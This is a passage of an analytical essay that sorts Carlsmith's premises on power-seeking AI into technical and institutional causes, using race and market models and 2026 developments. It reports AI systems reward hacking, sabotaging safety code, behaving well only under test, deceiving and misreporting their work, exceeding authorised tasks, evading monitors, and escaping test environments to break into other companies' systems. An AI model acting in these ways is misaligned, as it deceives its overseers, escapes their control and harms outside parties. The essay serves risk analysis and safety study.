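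Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave premise 2 probabilities ranging from 20% to 90%. The reviewer who gave 20% wanted more clarity about what agentic planning is and how much strategic awareness a system needs, which are questions about the technology. But one reviewer who gave 50% raised an economic doubt, that demand for machine learning might slow.

The economic system could still matter where specialised tools work almost as well as agents but cost more. A company under pressure from competitors would tend to choose the agents, while a public body might accept the extra cost for safety. Some people also claim that the Chinese government cares more about narrow applications, such as facial recognition, than about general AI. If so, a state might want different AI systems from a company. This part of premise 2 depends on institutions, but it covers only cases where tools and agents are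 close substitutes.

### Premise 2 after the arrival of agents

In 2021 Carlsmith pointed out that existing AI systems did not plan, did not understand their strategic position, or both. He thought this might be a clue to which systems would matter most to the economy. Since then, companies have used agents built on general-purpose language models for long tasks. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Employees of a company that sells agents are not neutral, but their heavy use of the agents also suggests that they value them.

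The evidence on training techniques also supports the premise, at least for work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers use the company's models mainly as assistants. People may therefore keep supplying the judgement while agents do the rest, and that arrangement might be profitable enough to weaken the incentive for full automation.

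On balance the 80% should rise, perhaps to the 90% that the superforecasters gave in 2023. If both figures were 90%, the first two premises would have an 81% chance of holding, compared with Carlsmith's 52%. Most of that increase comes from what the technology has turned out to do, and a government or an army would have much the same reason to want these systems.

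## Sorting the premise on alignment difficulty

If companies and governments would both want APS systems, the next question is whether either could build safe ones. Premise 3, to which Carlsmith gave 40%, is that building a practically PS-aligned APS system is much harder than building a power-seeking one that still looks good enough to deploy.

The gap can therefore close if better training methods make safe systems easier to build or, even with the same technology, if stricter buyers and courts make dangerous systems harder to sell. So premise 3 mixes technical and institutional parts more thoroughly than the premises on feasibility and incentives do.

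One way to separate the technical and institutional sources of alignment difficulty is to imagine a patient public developer, a single international laboratory with no rivals, shareholders or deadline. The difficulties this laboratory would still face come from the technology, and the rest come from institutions. The next question is whether the institutional difficulties are caused by markets in particular or by rivalry of any kind.

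### Difficulties that come from the technology

Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a proxy, a measure that usually correlates with what they want. A system that pursues the proxy hard enough can break that correlation. Carlsmith describes a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, which learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, moved its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it.

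A public laboratory would need proxies too, because no measure captures everything people mean by "helpful". But with nothing to sell, it could avoid some bad ones, such as clicks and profits, which companies have commercial reasons to use.

Even a perfect measure might not be enough. Much of modern machine learning searches for a system that scores well, which gives developers control over the score but not over the objective the system ends up with. Suppose developers want a system that finds its way out of mazes, and they reward it for exactly that, but a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training. The system may learn to look for green arrows. In a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it would then go to the arrow and ignore the exit. Carlsmith considers it an open question how often this will happen. The patient laboratory would face the same problem as long as it used the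 same methods.

The laboratory would also struggle to understand what it had built. Developers choose a neural network's size and how to train it, but they have to run experiments to find out what it can do, whereas engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they know the physics and design each part. Some researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these networks, but Carlsmith points out that companies can train larger models, and probably sell them, without waiting for the answer. The laboratory could wait, but that might not solve the whole problem, since people could understand how a network works and still be unable to predict an agent that reasons much better than they do.

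Finally, a system with flawed objectives may have a reason to behave well during testing, because passing the test gets it deployed. Carlsmith recounts a simple precedent in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating too quickly, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved a way to pass some of the time. This happened without a profit motive, and a patient developer who relied on tests could have the same problem.

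The importance of this last difficulty, deliberate deception, is less certain. Deception requires a system that cares about what happens after deployment, expects to gain from deceiving people and escapes detection by those watching for it. Carlsmith did not know how common that combination would be, which is one reason his estimate was no higher than 40%.

### Where the wording depends on institutions

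"Much harder" does not specify how much effort people have put into safety. Some gap in difficulty would exist in any economy, because safety is an additional requirement. It is easier to build an aeroplane that flies than one that flies safely in bad weather. But the size of the gap depends on how much alignment research people have done by the time they can build APS systems.

This makes it harder to hold technology fixed when comparing two economies, because alignment methods are also technology. If both economies inherit the same methods, the gap is the same in both. A fairer comparison gives them the same ability to build dangerous systems and lets each decide how much safety research to do first. The patient laboratory could then close part of the gap before building any such system, so this part of the premise would depend on institutions.

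The pressure to do less alignment work comes partly from what Carlsmith and others call the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost capability of using a safer method. A developer who uses the safer method falls behind one who does not. This applies to companies competing for customers and to armies that fear each other, so ending private ownership would remove only some of the pressure.

Whether a system is "superficially attractive to deploy" depends on who is judging it. A cleaning robot that sometimes kills the family cat will not sell, so buyers screen out misalignment they can see. Courts and regulators add to the cost of failure. Carlsmith mentions that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The systems that remain attractive are those with hidden faults, or those that benefit the people who deploy them while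 others bear the risk.

The patient laboratory would be less exposed to the second problem, because it would have no competitor to beat and would answer to everyone who might be harmed. It could still mistake a system with hidden faults for a safe one, or overestimate its ability to control a system. The decision to go ahead with a system known to be risky falls mainly under premise 4.

Carlsmith's figures imply that the premise's probability would drop from 40% to about 15% without strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a small clue to how much attractiveness matters. The 15% is not an estimate for a world without markets, because a public health service would find many of the same uses for such systems.

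The word "practically" makes the premise depend on the circumstances in which people place a system. Carlsmith says developers have to make a system safe on some set of inputs, and then they and others have to keep it within that set. The less developers achieve in the first task, the more everyone relies on the second. They can give a system a narrow speciality, keep it off the internet, watch it closely or make cooperation more rewarding than theft. A system that is excellent at one kind of medical research but poor at hacking and persuasion could be as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous.

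A developer without rivals could keep such limits for longer, but some demand for fewer limits would remain in any economy. Carlsmith suggests that systems with short-term objectives would be safer, since they would gain less from deceiving people now in order to have power later. But people also want machines to run factories and manage long experiments. Those jobs seem to require long-term planning, and a planned economy has factories to run too.

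Circumstances can affect alignment even when the AI systems themselves stay the same. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. A developer who chose the more effective arrangement would therefore have chosen the less aligned one.

The following table sorts the parts of premise 3.

| Part of the premise | Would a patient public developer without rivals face it? | Kind |
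|---|---|---|
| Imperfect proxies | Yes, although it could avoid commercial ones | Technical |
| Training that does not fix objectives | Yes, with present methods | Technical |
| Poor understanding of the system | Yes, but it could wait for better tools | Mostly technical |
| Good behaviour only during tests | Yes | Technical |
| Too little effort on alignment | Much less | Institutional, from markets and from rivalry |
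| Attractive despite the danger | Mainly through mistakes | Institutional, from all three drivers |
| Unsafe circumstances | Less, but demand for long-term planning would remain | Institutional, from all three drivers |

### Experiments on training and repair

When Carlsmith wrote, the evidence on the technical parts came mostly from toy systems and thought experiments. Researchers have since studied those parts in language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid et al. (2025) studied reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses, chosen because cheating was possible on them.

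The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed this.

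The experiment supports Carlsmith's worry about search, since the researchers rewarded one behaviour and the model developed others as well. But telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. A rushed company could use this remedy as easily as a patient laboratory, because it requires almost no extra resources. The researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary models sabotage code.

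Researchers have also studied how much of the repair AI systems could do themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced several faults in language models, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with little human help.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to research fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again. They had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

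According to Anthropic, whose model Claude did the research, the agents fixed all ten failures without making the model less capable. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Because the agents were optimising proxies, they might only have taught the model to pass particular tests. The researchers checked for this with benchmarks they had withheld from the agents and with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates long conversations with hostile users. The best methods held up on both, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had developed them on.

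This makes the first of Carlsmith's two difficulties look smaller for failures that people can measure. It is weaker evidence about a system that recognises every available test and waits to misbehave, because the method needs a score that reveals the fault. A model 4.7 times larger is also far from a machine that outthinks its overseers. A third Anthropic project addressed that problem more directly by having AI agents research how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers at this as well.

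If these results carry over to more capable systems, developers could advance alignment research by using more computing power. Technical difficulty would then account for less of the premise, and more of what remained would depend on how much computing power developers chose to use for this research. The experiments so far point in opposite directions. The 2025 experiment found that realistic training can lead to wider misbehaviour, while the 2026 experiments found that persistent effort can remove many known faults. None of these experiments involved an APS system, so there is little reason to move Carlsmith's 40% far either way.

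### A model of misaligned agents in a market

None of these experiments varied the economy around the AI system. Pinter (2026) modeled that side of the problem mathematically in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper written at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The model describes firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents.

Each agent divides its firm's capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. It chooses the division that maximises

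m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

The terms have the following meanings:

- A is the capacity that the firm has installed, and b is the amount that the agent diverts to the unauthorised task. That leaves A − b for useful work.
- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit from the useful work after it has hired workers and paid them.
- X is the total amount that agents divert across all firms. As X rises, so does the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the output of the whole economy.
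- m(X) is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep once they allow for that event. If a common loss has a 10% chance and would destroy half of all income, m is 95%.
- f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. Each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to this reward than the one before.

The owner knows what the agent is maximising but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until another unit would add as much to f(b) as it would subtract from expected profit.

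Price changes limit how much capacity the agent diverts from useful work, because diversion makes that work more valuable. Suppose agents at every software firm start spending more of their capacity on passing evaluations. The firms then have less useful AI to combine with their engineers, so they want fewer engineers, and wages fall until everyone has work again. At lower wages, each remaining unit of useful AI earns more profit. Since the agent cares partly about profit, it has a stronger reason to stop diverting capacity.

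With Pinter's illustrative values, diverting half of all capacity would raise the profit from one more unit of useful work by about 59% if wages stayed the same, and by about 74% once they had fallen. So most of the restraint in this example comes from the scarcity of useful work, and falling wages strengthen it.

The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. When agents divert more, a loss becomes more likely and m(X) falls, so profit counts for less. The reward f(b) does not shrink, because an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. Diversion therefore becomes relatively more attractive, and further diversion raises the risk again.

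These two effects can produce several stable or unstable outcomes from the same starting point. In Pinter's example, a common loss destroys 99% of output, and the model has three equilibria, which are levels of diversion at which the agents' expectations come true. The last two columns below follow from his equations.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
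|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 14% | 99% |
| About 35% | 83% | 92% |
| About 87% | 99% | 66% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in what agents expect would grow. The other two are stable. The agents have the same objective and technology in both, but they divert 3% of capacity in one and 87% in the other. If agents expect others to behave, it is in their interest to behave too.

Pinter assumes the misaligned goal. The term f(b) stays in the agent's objective whatever happens to prices, while the amount of misbehaviour depends on the market. If the weight on the unauthorised task is small enough, the agent diverts nothing, although its objective is still flawed. This resembles the difference between Carlsmith's two standards, since such an agent behaves well in the circumstances it meets but might not in others. The resemblance is limited, because wasting a firm's computing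 power on test scores is very different from seeking power over people.

### How much of the model depends on markets

Pinter does not compare economic systems, but his equations allow a rough comparison. If a planner assigned a fixed number of workers to each plant, and the agents cared about the plant's output instead of profit, the last unit of useful AI would be worth exactly what it is worth in the market after wages adjust, and the agents would divert the same amount. In this simple case, the market restrains misaligned agents no better than the planner does. The planner could lose that restraint, however, by rewarding agents for something unrelated to what the plant actually produced. Soviet-style output targets would carry this risk if plants could meet them with useless goods.

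Markets matter more for investment. Each owner in the model takes the risk of a common loss as given, because one firm's capacity barely affects it. But when all firms install more capacity, agents divert more and everyone's risk rises. In one of Pinter's examples, competing firms install 1 unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for people. A public owner who counted the risk to everybody could choose 0.86.

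That result does not hold in every version of the model. In an economy with two sectors, such as software and consumer devices, more AI in one sector can make the other sector's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws the other sector's agents back to useful work. Pinter gives an example in which the market invests too little in one of the two sectors. A small expansion of that sector made people better off in 25 of the 27 combinations he tested, which varied the strength of the agents' unauthorised rewards. Restricting AI investment in every sector would therefore be a crude remedy even if markets caused the problem.

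His analysis of verification bears most directly on whether safe systems will be "much harder" to build. Owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that weaken the agent's incentive to pursue the unauthorised task. If all firms moved a little of their spending from capacity to checks, people would be better off, because agents would divert less and the risk of a common loss would fall. No firm has enough reason to do this alone, since most of the benefit goes to others. The same reasoning would apply to two rival states that each ignored the risk to the other. Adding checks without cutting capacity does not always help, because the extra useful work raises wages, and higher wages make diversion more tempting again.

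Pinter's model is theoretical and uses no data on real firms. To gauge the size of the effects, he asked four language models, three times each, to estimate its main parameters for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms, and took the central values of their answers. All twelve answers implied a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and a chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from common risk added almost nothing.

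These figures are weak evidence. Pinter acknowledges that the low level of diversion was largely an input, because he had asked the language models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied were also far more pessimistic than the central ones, implying a common loss with a probability of about 68% and 83%. He suggests estimating his model from records of how much capacity real agents divert, and how their choices change with prices and with the rules firms use to reward them. Such records could show how the market affects misbehaviour, but the model would still take the agents' goals as given, so it could not test the claim that an economy built on growth produces AI systems that seek growth.

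## Sorting the premise on deployment and harmful power-seeking

Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, the likely result would be very few flights, not constant crashes. In the same way, people might respond to the difficulty of building safe APS systems by not using them. Premise 4, to which he gave 65%, is that somebody will nevertheless deploy systems that are not practically PS-aligned, and that these systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

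Deployment is normally a decision, so this premise depends more on institutions than the earlier ones do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI risk in general is not a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because its size depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. But people in different economies could make the same bad choice for different reasons, so the premise still needs sorting.

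### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers at a company, laboratory or government who have built an APS system. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. The system is in fact misaligned and will seek power if they deploy it. Their decision depends on how likely they think this is, and on what they expect to gain or lose in each case.

The people who deploy a system may not know that it would seek power in harmful ways. Their beliefs depend on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, and how closely the tests resemble the conditions of actual use. The system may also have deceived them, and if they have never seen a failure of this kind, they may not look for one.

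The benefits of deploying a system range from profit to prestige, and a company can gain some of them even if the system is misaligned. It might earn money from the system for years before anything goes wrong, or expect to contain problems when they arise. Decision-makers weigh these benefits against lost sales, lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. They may also fear for their own families, or care about strangers who would suffer.

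An example with invented numbers shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from a system that behaves well. If the system is misaligned, it will cause $1 trillion of damage, but the company will lose only $50 billion. The company thinks there is a 5% chance of misalignment, so its expected gain is

(95% × $10 billion) − (5% × $50 billion) = $7 billion.

The company deploys the system. If it had to bear all of the damage, the same decision would have an expected loss of about $40 billion, and a public developer that counted harm to everybody would refuse. Now suppose that the public developer's tests wrongly convince it that the chance of misalignment is only 0.5%. Its calculation becomes

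(99.5% × $10 billion) − (0.5% × $1,000 billion) ≈ $5 billion,

and it deploys the system too. A change of ownership could correct the company's disregard for other people's losses, but it would not by itself correct the public developer's mistake about the system.

### Four factors that make bad deployment more likely

Carlsmith highlights four influences on deployment decisions: externalities and competition, how many people can make them, how useful systems prove in testing, and deception.

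#### Externalities and competition

An externality is a cost, such as the harm from carbon emissions, that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Governments have less reason than private companies to ignore such costs, because they answer to more people, but they can still ignore harm to foreigners. Nobody in any present economy answers to future generations, who in Carlsmith's view would bear the largest costs. So externalities are partly specific to markets, and a different economic system would reduce them but not eliminate them.

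Unlike climate change, a large enough AI failure could quickly kill the people who caused it, which should make them more careful. But each deployment may add only a little risk, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Carlsmith also notes that people have knowingly risked their lives for national victory, ideology and scientific discovery, so the prospect of death does not rule out a reckless decision.

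Competition makes the problem worse when being ahead is valuable, because the alignment tax puts developers who use safer methods at a disadvantage. If one developer cuts its safety work to stay ahead, others may do the same to catch up, which gives the leader a reason to cut more. This can happen among armies as well as companies.

#### The number of actors

Once some developers can build APS systems, more will learn how. They will differ in caution, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause harm. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of refusing to deploy a dangerous system, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 35%. With three developers it is 73%.

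Developers who think alike or use the same safety methods do not decide independently, which makes the difference smaller than it would be if they did. Carlsmith also expects some link between responsibility and access to money and talent. But developers who neglect safety may improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

Private ownership increases the number of developers, because anyone with enough capital can start a company. Central planning could leave one developer in each country able to build the systems. This factor would therefore shrink under central planning, even if planners were no more careful than the average company.

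#### Usefulness in testing

Carlsmith illustrates the third influence with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are more intelligent than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they do not care about helping humans and would take power if that got them more food. If a pandemic started, there would be great pressure to use them, and politicians who refused their advice would lose elections to those who accepted it.

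Most of this pressure to deploy would exist in any economy, because a planned economy also faces pandemics and its leaders also have rivals. Profit is one more motive among many. The danger of deploying is technical, because even a system that behaves well through extensive tests may behave differently in new circumstances or after gaining new abilities.

#### Deception

Deception is the most technical of the four. A system that wants to be deployed might behave well in tests, and it might also appeal to its developers' concern for its welfare, whether or not that concern is justified. Developers will probably catch clumsy attempts by weaker systems first, but Carlsmith compares this to catching children in a lie, which is poor preparation for catching adults much cleverer than oneself. An economic system can affect how hard developers look for deception, but it has no obvious effect on how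 well a capable system can hide it.

### A model of a race between developers

Competition is the factor that people most often blame on capitalism, so it is worth examining on its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can speed up by giving up safety. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
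- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams differ greatly in capability, and a team gains little by cutting safety.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
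- e is the enmity between teams. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

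#### A worked case

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same level of safety, so each wins half the time.

If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. This adds s points to its expected payoff, because the AI works with probability s and losing to the rival is worth nothing. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by one point in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. The cut therefore raises the team's payoff whenever s is greater than 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5.

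At that level, the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains an advantage, because each is still equally likely to win. Each team's expected score in equilibrium is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

The general formula when nobody knows any capabilities is

s = μ / (e × n),

as long as this comes to less than 1. If it does not, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

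| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

#### More teams, more enmity and more information

Adding teams usually increases the danger. A team with four rivals would probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking a risk. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

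More enmity always increases the danger. Information also increases it, so the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind has a reason to cut safety to stay in front. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the other values, as the last two rows show.

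This result applies to information about capability, not to information about how careful developers are being. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity.

#### Ownership in the race model

The model has no variable for private ownership, prices or profit. The teams could be companies, ministries or armies. The economic system matters only if it changes the values that go into the formulas.

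Suppose five companies in two countries are racing with an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. The chance of disaster is 60%. If each government replaced its companies with one public laboratory, there would be two teams. But a state that fears conquest may hate losing more than a company that fears lower sales. If enmity therefore rose to 1, the chance of disaster would fall only to 50%. If the companies' enmity had been 0.3, public ownership would have raised the chance from 33% to 50%. These values are invented, but they show why the number of teams and the hostility between them have to be considered together. In this model, a single international project would have no rival and so no reason to give up any safety.

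The model leaves out much of Carlsmith's account. Each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and counts a disaster as a total loss, so no team misjudges the risk or ignores harm to outsiders. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, and one team wins everything, whereas real AI companies keep overtaking one another. The model shows that rivalry can be enough to produce a dangerous race without a market, but not how likely such a race is.

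### Where the 35% doubt comes from

Carlsmith gives three reasons why harm above $1 trillion might not happen even if the earlier premises are true. Two depend mainly on institutions, with some help from markets.

#### Warning shots

He expects smaller failures to come first, so the premise requires people to respond to them inadequately. How they respond depends on institutions. Private companies may hide failures to protect their reputations. Having no shareholders would not be enough to prevent this, since a state that runs its own laboratory may hide failures to protect its leaders. A public developer with independent inspectors might learn more from a failure than either.

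Warning shots also have a technical side, since they occur only if weaker systems misbehave where people can see it. Carlsmith notes that as systems get better at predicting the results of their actions, they should make fewer mistakes that lead to their detection. A period without warning shots might then mean that systems had become safer, or only that they had become better at avoiding detection.

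#### Limited capabilities

Misaligned systems may pursue only short-term objectives, or lack the abilities needed for damage on this scale. What a system could do is a technical question, but whether developers choose to build narrow systems is an institutional one. Competitors of any kind make that choice harder, as they do the precautions discussed under premise 3.

#### Incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake

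Carlsmith lists market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others as incentives to avoid very large mistakes. Only market pressure is specific to markets, and here it favours safety. Customers avoid products they do not trust, injured people sue, and investors worry about both. Carlsmith expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they were widely used, and perhaps safer than necessary, since they could have replaced worse human drivers earlier.

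Investors do not always punish caution. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, however, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays costly.

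Market discipline is also weakest for the largest disasters, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion when it announced the delay, so a $1 trillion bill would take most of it. A company worth $50 billion would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

States can also make mistakes of nearly this size. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars.

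The table shows how each part of the premise might change under central planning in each country, with rival states still present.

| Part of the premise | Kind | Likely change in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Externalities | Institutional, partly market-specific | Lower at home, little change for harm abroad |
| Competition | Institutional, from markets and from rivalry | Lower at home, perhaps higher between states |
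| Number of actors | Institutional | Lower |
| Usefulness in testing | Mostly technical | About the same |
| Deception | Technical | About the same |
| Response to warning shots | Mostly institutional | Could go either way |
| Limited capabilities | Technical and institutional | Slightly lower if planners accept narrower systems |
| Incentives to avoid mistakes | Institutional, partly market-specific | Higher unless something replaces lawsuits and lost sales |

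### Anthropic's changed promise

Three events in 2026 provide some evidence about how developers behave under these pressures. One is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. In September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise.

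Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately do worse than if they acted together. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

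Anthropic's old promise already had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version let it do so if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The new policy starts from a lower level of protection and adds stronger measures only if other companies adopt them too or Anthropic has a clear lead.

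In terms of the race model, Anthropic had said it would hold its safety level fixed, but it now lets that level depend on its rivals' choices. Those choices could raise the level or lower it. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost is similar. They disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep.

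They also describe how the old policy could have distorted Anthropic's beliefs. Declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have triggered expensive protections or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Carlsmith treats beliefs and costs separately, but here the costs could influence the beliefs. Officials in a planned economy would face the same temptation if admitting a danger meant missing a target.

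The collective action problem is mostly rivalry pressure, since public laboratories that feared falling behind could make the same argument. However, Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If he is right, a single American public developer could slow down by several months before a foreign rival caught up, so central planning would reduce the rivalry pressure but not remove it.

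That looser race matters to Anthropic too. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei ruled out stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Socialist planners in a country with hostile neighbours could give much the same reason.

Tighter regulation would remove some of the pressure behind Anthropic's decision while the company stayed private. Its policy recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and that countries coordinate their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed part of its difficulty on a political climate hostile to regulation.

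### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model deceived more than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

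This supports Carlsmith's expectation that developers have strong reasons to hold back systems they do not trust. Here the reasons were commercial as well as safety-related, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives false reports is also a poor product. OpenAI's reputation was also at stake, since it was already under scrutiny after earlier incidents. A state laboratory building an agent for its own use would have no customers to lose, though its users would still want accurate reports.

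The technical part of the decision was a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Any developer that wanted a persistent agent, including an army, would face the same trade-off.

But the case is weak evidence about systems whose faults the tests miss, and Carlsmith worries most about those. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its misbehaviour was visible. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests, which would make such a decision harder.

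### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had escaped their test environment and reached the open internet without anyone deciding to release them.

Carlsmith calls this kind of event unintentional deployment. A system that people mean to confine gains influence over the world anyway, and no one weighs the benefits and drawbacks of deploying it. The incident caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, and it is uncertain whether the models were APS systems. But it shows that deciding not to deploy a system is not enough, because the confinement also has to work.

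KTVU lists disclosures similar to OpenAI's by three other companies during the summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Google reported that a model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Meta's model broke into another company during a security test by an outside firm, and Meta attributed the break-in to a misconfiguration.

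A misconfigured test is an ordinary human error that a public laboratory could also make. A public laboratory would have to run similar tests, because developers cannot learn how dangerous a system is without testing its abilities, and a military laboratory would probably run more of them. Competition may still have contributed by leading more companies to run such tests and to work faster, but the companies' disclosures do not establish this. The technical part is clearer, because a model that leaves its test environment is doing something its developers did not intend, whether they work for a company or a government.

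These events give reasons to both raise and lower Carlsmith's 65%. OpenAI held back a faulty model, somewhat against its own interests, which supports his doubts about the premise. But failures at four companies in one year make it harder to believe that developers would keep a more dangerous system contained, and Anthropic's new policy makes a unilateral pause less certain. The premise also counts only deployed systems, so, read strictly, it excludes the route that the Hugging Face models took. It seems reasonable to keep the 65% and add escapes during testing to the estimate separately. Carlsmith meant to cover such cases with the one or two percentage points he allowed for catastrophes outside his six premises, but after 2026 that allowance looks low.

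## Sorting the premises on disempowerment and catastrophe

Premise 5, to which Carlsmith gave 40%, is that power-seeking AI, after causing a trillion dollars of damage, will go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Countries have recovered from disasters that cost more than that. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

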